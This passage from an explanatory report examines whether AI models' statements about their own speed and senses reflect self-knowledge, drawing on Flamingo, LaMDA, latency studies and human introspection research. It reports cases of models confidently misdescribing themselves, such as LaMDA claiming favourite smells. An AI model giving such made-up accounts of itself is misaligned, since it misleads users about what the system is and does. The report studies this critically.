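Most people who come across a speed claim see only the claim and its context. Flamingo's denial appeared in a context that made it look like a test result.

### The figure and the caption

Alayrac and colleagues print the Stroop dialogue on a page of similar conversations, in which nearly all of Flamingo's answers describe a picture. A reader can look at the white dog and confirm that it is sitting. In another dialogue, Flamingo wrongly describes a monster as made of vegetables, and the user corrects it. After a few of these checks, the reader has some reason to trust the page. "I am not affected by this difference" has the same layout as the other answers, but the reader cannot check it against a picture. Alayrac and colleagues write that Flamingo can "reply to questions that can not be guessed by language alone". This is true of the questions about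 ink colours, but Flamingo could answer "How about you?" from language alone.

The page also contains only selected samples, and selection can make rare behaviour look normal. As an invented example, suppose Flamingo gives a certain kind of impressive answer in one conversation out of ten. Someone who tries ten conversations and prints the best has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one such answer. Alayrac and colleagues print failures too, but on a different page. In one, a user shows Flamingo a photograph and asks whom the person is texting. Nobody could tell from the photograph, but Flamingo replies "The driver." Flamingo's denial closely resembles this guess, and readers would probably have trusted the denial less if the two had appeared together.

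The paper's caption mentions the hidden prompt and where to find it. DeepMind's announcement shows the exchange without that note, and Alayrac and colleagues describe Flamingo's dialogue abilities there as "out-of-the-box". A reader could easily assume that Flamingo presented itself as a machine without being told to. The announcement's caption also credits the model with "passing" the Stroop test. Passing a test usually involves a measurement, so the denial looks like a summary of the result, but nobody reported any response times.

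### Fluent answers in the first person

A language model can produce the sentence "I'm not affected" without having observed anything, so it is a mistake to assume that it has noticed how it is doing, as we normally would if a person said the same thing.

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas describes asking LaMDA whether it had a sense of smell. LaMDA said that it did, and that its favourite smells were a spring rain shower and the desert after rain. It had no sense of smell, but its training favoured this kind of answer because raters marked its replies for being sensible and specific. When the question was about its favourite island, "I'd have to say Hawaii" got a good mark, while "I don't know" got a bad one for being sensible but not specific. By the same standard, "About three seconds" would be a better answer to "How long did that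 take you?" than "I have no way of knowing".

The evidence is less clear on how much first-person language persuades people. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) asked people to compare descriptions of AI products. They put more trust in the version that presented the product as thinking or knowing in 363 of 642 comparisons, or 56.5 percent. Descriptions that gave the product agency or used biological metaphors had no reliable advantage. All of these descriptions were in the third person, though. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people trusted simulated chatbots less when the chatbots attributed reasoning to themselves.

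So people don't believe everything a chatbot says about itself. But both studies measured trust in a product or a chatbot, not belief in a particular claim. Someone could dislike a chatbot's boasting and still believe that it is fast.

### True statements and self-knowledge

A true statement is good evidence of self-knowledge only if the model would probably have said something else without that knowledge. A reader who times Flamingo and finds no delay may therefore be too quick to conclude that it knew its own speed.

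Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the denial came from accurate introspection and a 90 percent chance that it was a learned answer. If conflicting words don't delay Flamingo, accurate introspection would always lead to a denial. Suppose a learned answer would be a denial 80 percent of the time. After the reader confirms that the denial is true, the probability of introspection is

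$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 0.12$$

The confirmation has raised the probability from 10 percent to only 12. (The starting figures are invented, and the earlier argument that Flamingo has no internal signal of clock time would put the 10 percent much lower.)

A better test is to vary the speed and see whether the model's answers change with it. If an engineer slowed half of a model's replies at random and asked after each one, "Were you slower than usual just now?", a model that always said no would be right only half the time. Claude Opus 4.8's answers on programming tasks were accurate on average mostly because of a habitual guess, so they would have failed a test like this.

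### Quick replies and hard work

Agüera y Arcas remarks that it can be hard to shake the idea that LaMDA is a "who" and not an "it", but that the "main giveaway" is how quickly even long replies appear. He is right that no person could write a long reply almost instantly, but the speed doesn't mean that the reply took little computation. By the usual estimate for a model of LaMDA's size, a 200-token reply takes about 55 trillion operations. LaMDA also generated about twenty candidate replies in parallel and used the same model to choose the one the user saw.

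People judge answers partly by how long they take to begin. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used GPT-4o for three writing or advice tasks. Each person had a fixed wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every reply began. The 2-second group rated the replies 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 and 6.11 for the other two groups. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, and the delay accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in the ratings. The delay had no reliable effect on trust.

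The program started GPT-4o's reply immediately and held it back until the assigned delay was over, so a longer wait did not mean more processing. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 still interpreted it as the AI thinking or processing. Others suspected a technical problem, and the largest group, 63 people, said the delay made little or no difference.

People may be less forgiving of delays in a spoken-style conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that delays reduced people's trust and willingness to continue talking. Of the 54 participants, 25 gave fast replies as the main reason for choosing their favourite agent. Users can therefore read a pause as a sign of either care or incompetence, depending on what they expect.

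*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports the largest effect. It studies compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. To save money, the site stored some answers. When another visitor sent the same prompt, the site randomly either replayed a stored answer or had the model write a new one. New answers appeared as the model wrote them and typically took 4.3 seconds, while replays typically took 0.3 seconds.

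A replay repeats an earlier answer word for word, so Chen and colleagues could compare votes on identical text. Excluding ties, they found 265 answers that had received votes in both forms. These answers won 57 percent of the votes when visitors watched them appear gradually, but only 29 percent as replays. Visitors were also 12 percentage points more likely to call the same text superficial when it was a replay, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Speed can't make a text incorrect, so the delivery must have affected some visitors' judgement of the content.

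Visitors may have assumed that an instant answer took less effort, or they may have found text easier to read when it appeared gradually. Chen and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations. If visitors did infer low effort, they were right about the replay, which took almost no work, but the model had done the usual amount of work when it first wrote the answer.

Readers did not favor answers that took longer. In 324,029 conversations where both answers appeared gradually, Chen and colleagues used days when a model's provider was busy to estimate the effect of delay. Doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. This doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues, who delayed only the first word. Delay did make visitors less likely to continue. On average, 23 percent asked a second question, but they were 1.3 percentage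 points less likely to do so when the first exchange took twice as long.

Developers can also create an impression of effort by displaying the model's "thinking". Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, had 234 people ask a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. Before the advice, two of the three groups saw a panel for five seconds containing a first-person statement about the chatbot's aims. People who read an emotionally supportive statement rated the chatbot's warmth 4.7 out of 7, compared with 4.0 in the group without a panel. A statement about expertise raised scores for understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100. Each difference is roughly four-tenths of a standard deviation. Ratings of competence did not reliably differ.

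One participant wrote that the chatbot seemed to be "deliberating my circumstances", but neither the panel's duration nor its content showed how the chatbot arrived at its advice. The panel always stayed up for five seconds, and the researchers had instructed the model to describe the chatbot's values, not its reply.

The group without a panel also had no five-second wait, so the wait may have contributed to the difference. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) avoided much of this problem in an experiment with about 750 people. Participants who saw no reasoning watched an "AI is thinking" animation for as long as the brief version of the reasoning took to display. As the title indicates, showing the reasoning increased trust. The animation also suggested how long the AI took to think, though the experimenters had chosen its length.

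A long wait can still be a sign of extra work when a reasoning model is answering. But how quickly a reply arrives can't confirm its claim about speed. If Flamingo had answered "I am slower too", the user would probably have received the reply even sooner, because the sentence is shorter.

### Learned answers can be true

Readers who know how language models work may make the opposite mistake and assume that a learned answer must be false. Flamingo almost certainly learned from text both the name of the test and the fact that humans are slower when word and colour conflict. The name is correct, and Stroop's measurements confirm the slowdown.

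These answers are more trustworthy than the denial because psychologists had measured people's performance and published the results long before anyone trained Flamingo, while nobody had measured Flamingo's performance on the test and written about it. The denial is therefore weak evidence about Flamingo's speed, but that doesn't suggest it is false. The model's design still gives us good reason to expect almost no delay on one-word answers. Readers who conclude that conflicting words must slow Flamingo down, because it is only imitating text, end up further from the truth than readers who simply believe the denial.

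A learned answer can also be partly true. Agüera y Arcas quotes Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, on what colours meant to her. Pink made her think of a baby's cheek, and lilac of faces she had loved, because it was her teacher's favourite colour. She had learned about colour from other people's words, but the associations were real. He suggests that LaMDA has its own associations with smells, also learned from language. This may be a fair defence of LaMDA's associations with rain, but it doesn't mean that LaMDA can smell.

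### Would a person's report be any better?

People can be wrong about their own reaction times, even right after responding. Still, we might be more inclined to believe a person who said "It didn't slow me down" after taking the Stroop test than a language model that said the same.

Psychologists have studied this with dual-task experiments, in which a person responds to two signals in quick succession. If the second signal comes very soon after the first, the response to it is delayed. The usual explanation is that people can make only one of the two decisions at a time. Corallo and colleagues (2008) and Marti and colleagues (2010) asked participants to estimate both reaction times after every trial, and the estimates did not include the delay. Marti and colleagues suggested that people don't become aware of the second signal until they have finished deciding about the first, so they start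 timing too late.

Bryce and Bratzke (2014), in *Introspective reports of reaction times in dual-tasks reflect experienced difficulty*, tested another explanation, that people judge their speed by how difficult the task felt. Sixteen participants responded to a high or low tone and then to a plus or minus sign partly obscured by random squares. When the sign came 50 milliseconds after the tone, they responded to it 366 milliseconds more slowly than when it came 1,250 milliseconds after. Their estimates did not reflect this delay, which was caused by waiting rather than difficulty. When the sign was harder to make out, they took only 49 milliseconds longer, but their estimates rose by 66 milliseconds.

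In a second experiment, the sign came first and the tone second. The delay at the shortest gap was 602 milliseconds, and this time the participants reported being slower, though by much less than they really were. They also made more errors on the tone at short gaps and rated it more difficult. Bryce and Bratzke conclude that people base their estimates largely on difficulty, although the first experiment suggests that they also use some information about time.

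People are likely to be right when they say the Stroop test slowed them down, because the conflicting words feel harder and also take longer. They are less reliable when something other than difficulty causes the delay. GPT-5 also seemed to judge time by difficulty, but it could do this from a description of the task, whereas Bryce and Bratzke's participants had just done the task they were rating.

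People's explanations of their behaviour can be even less reliable than their estimates. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour using common beliefs about why people do things, which is why an outsider can often give the same explanation. These explanations are self-inferences, as this report uses the term.

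In the best-known reply, *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks and when. People can often report accurately what they are paying attention to, such as the steps of a calculation as they do it. They do much worse when asked later about a cause they may never have noticed. So if someone taking the Stroop test says "I nearly said yellow", we have more reason to believe that than their later explanation of why they were slow.

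### Checking a new speed claim

Suppose a user gives a chatbot a 200-page report, asks a question about it, and then asks whether the length caused a delay. The chatbot replies, "Not at all. Long documents don't slow me down." (This example is invented.)

The user first needs to work out whether the claim is about the wait before the first word, the speed at which the rest of the answer appears, or the total time. A reader could even take it to mean that the chatbot makes no more mistakes with long documents than with short ones. The most natural meaning here is the wait before the first word, since that is when the chatbot reads the report.

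If the conversation contains no timestamps, the model's input has no record of the wait. It does include the report, which is about 100,000 tokens long at 500 tokens a page. For a model shaped like Chinchilla, reading that much text takes about 190 times as much arithmetic as reading two pages. A sound inference about its own speed would therefore be that long documents do cause a delay. The chatbot said the opposite, so its reply looks more like a learned answer.

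The user can then look for the full prompt, because the company that runs the chatbot may have included a line such as "You handle documents of any length with ease". If so, the reply may just be repeating the company's advertising. If the company doesn't publish its prompt, a developer may be able to ask the same model again without it.

Rewording the question can reveal how much the answer depends on the user's expectations. The user could ask "How much longer did you need because of the length?" and "Were you just as fast as usual?" in separate new conversations. If the chatbot accepts the premise of both questions, its answers are weak evidence of its speed. The user could also ask whether a typical language model would take longer to read 200 pages than two. If the chatbot says yes, it has the relevant general knowledge but didn't apply it to itself.

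Finally, the user should measure the wait, for example by sending a two-page document and the 200-page report twenty times each, in random order and in new conversations, and asking for a one-word answer every time. They should also change the first line on each attempt, because some services store the results of processing a text and can reuse them when it is sent again. If the typical wait is one second for the short document and eight for the long one, the claim is false. If the waits are the same, the claim is true of that service, but the user knows this from the measurements, not from the chatbot's answer.
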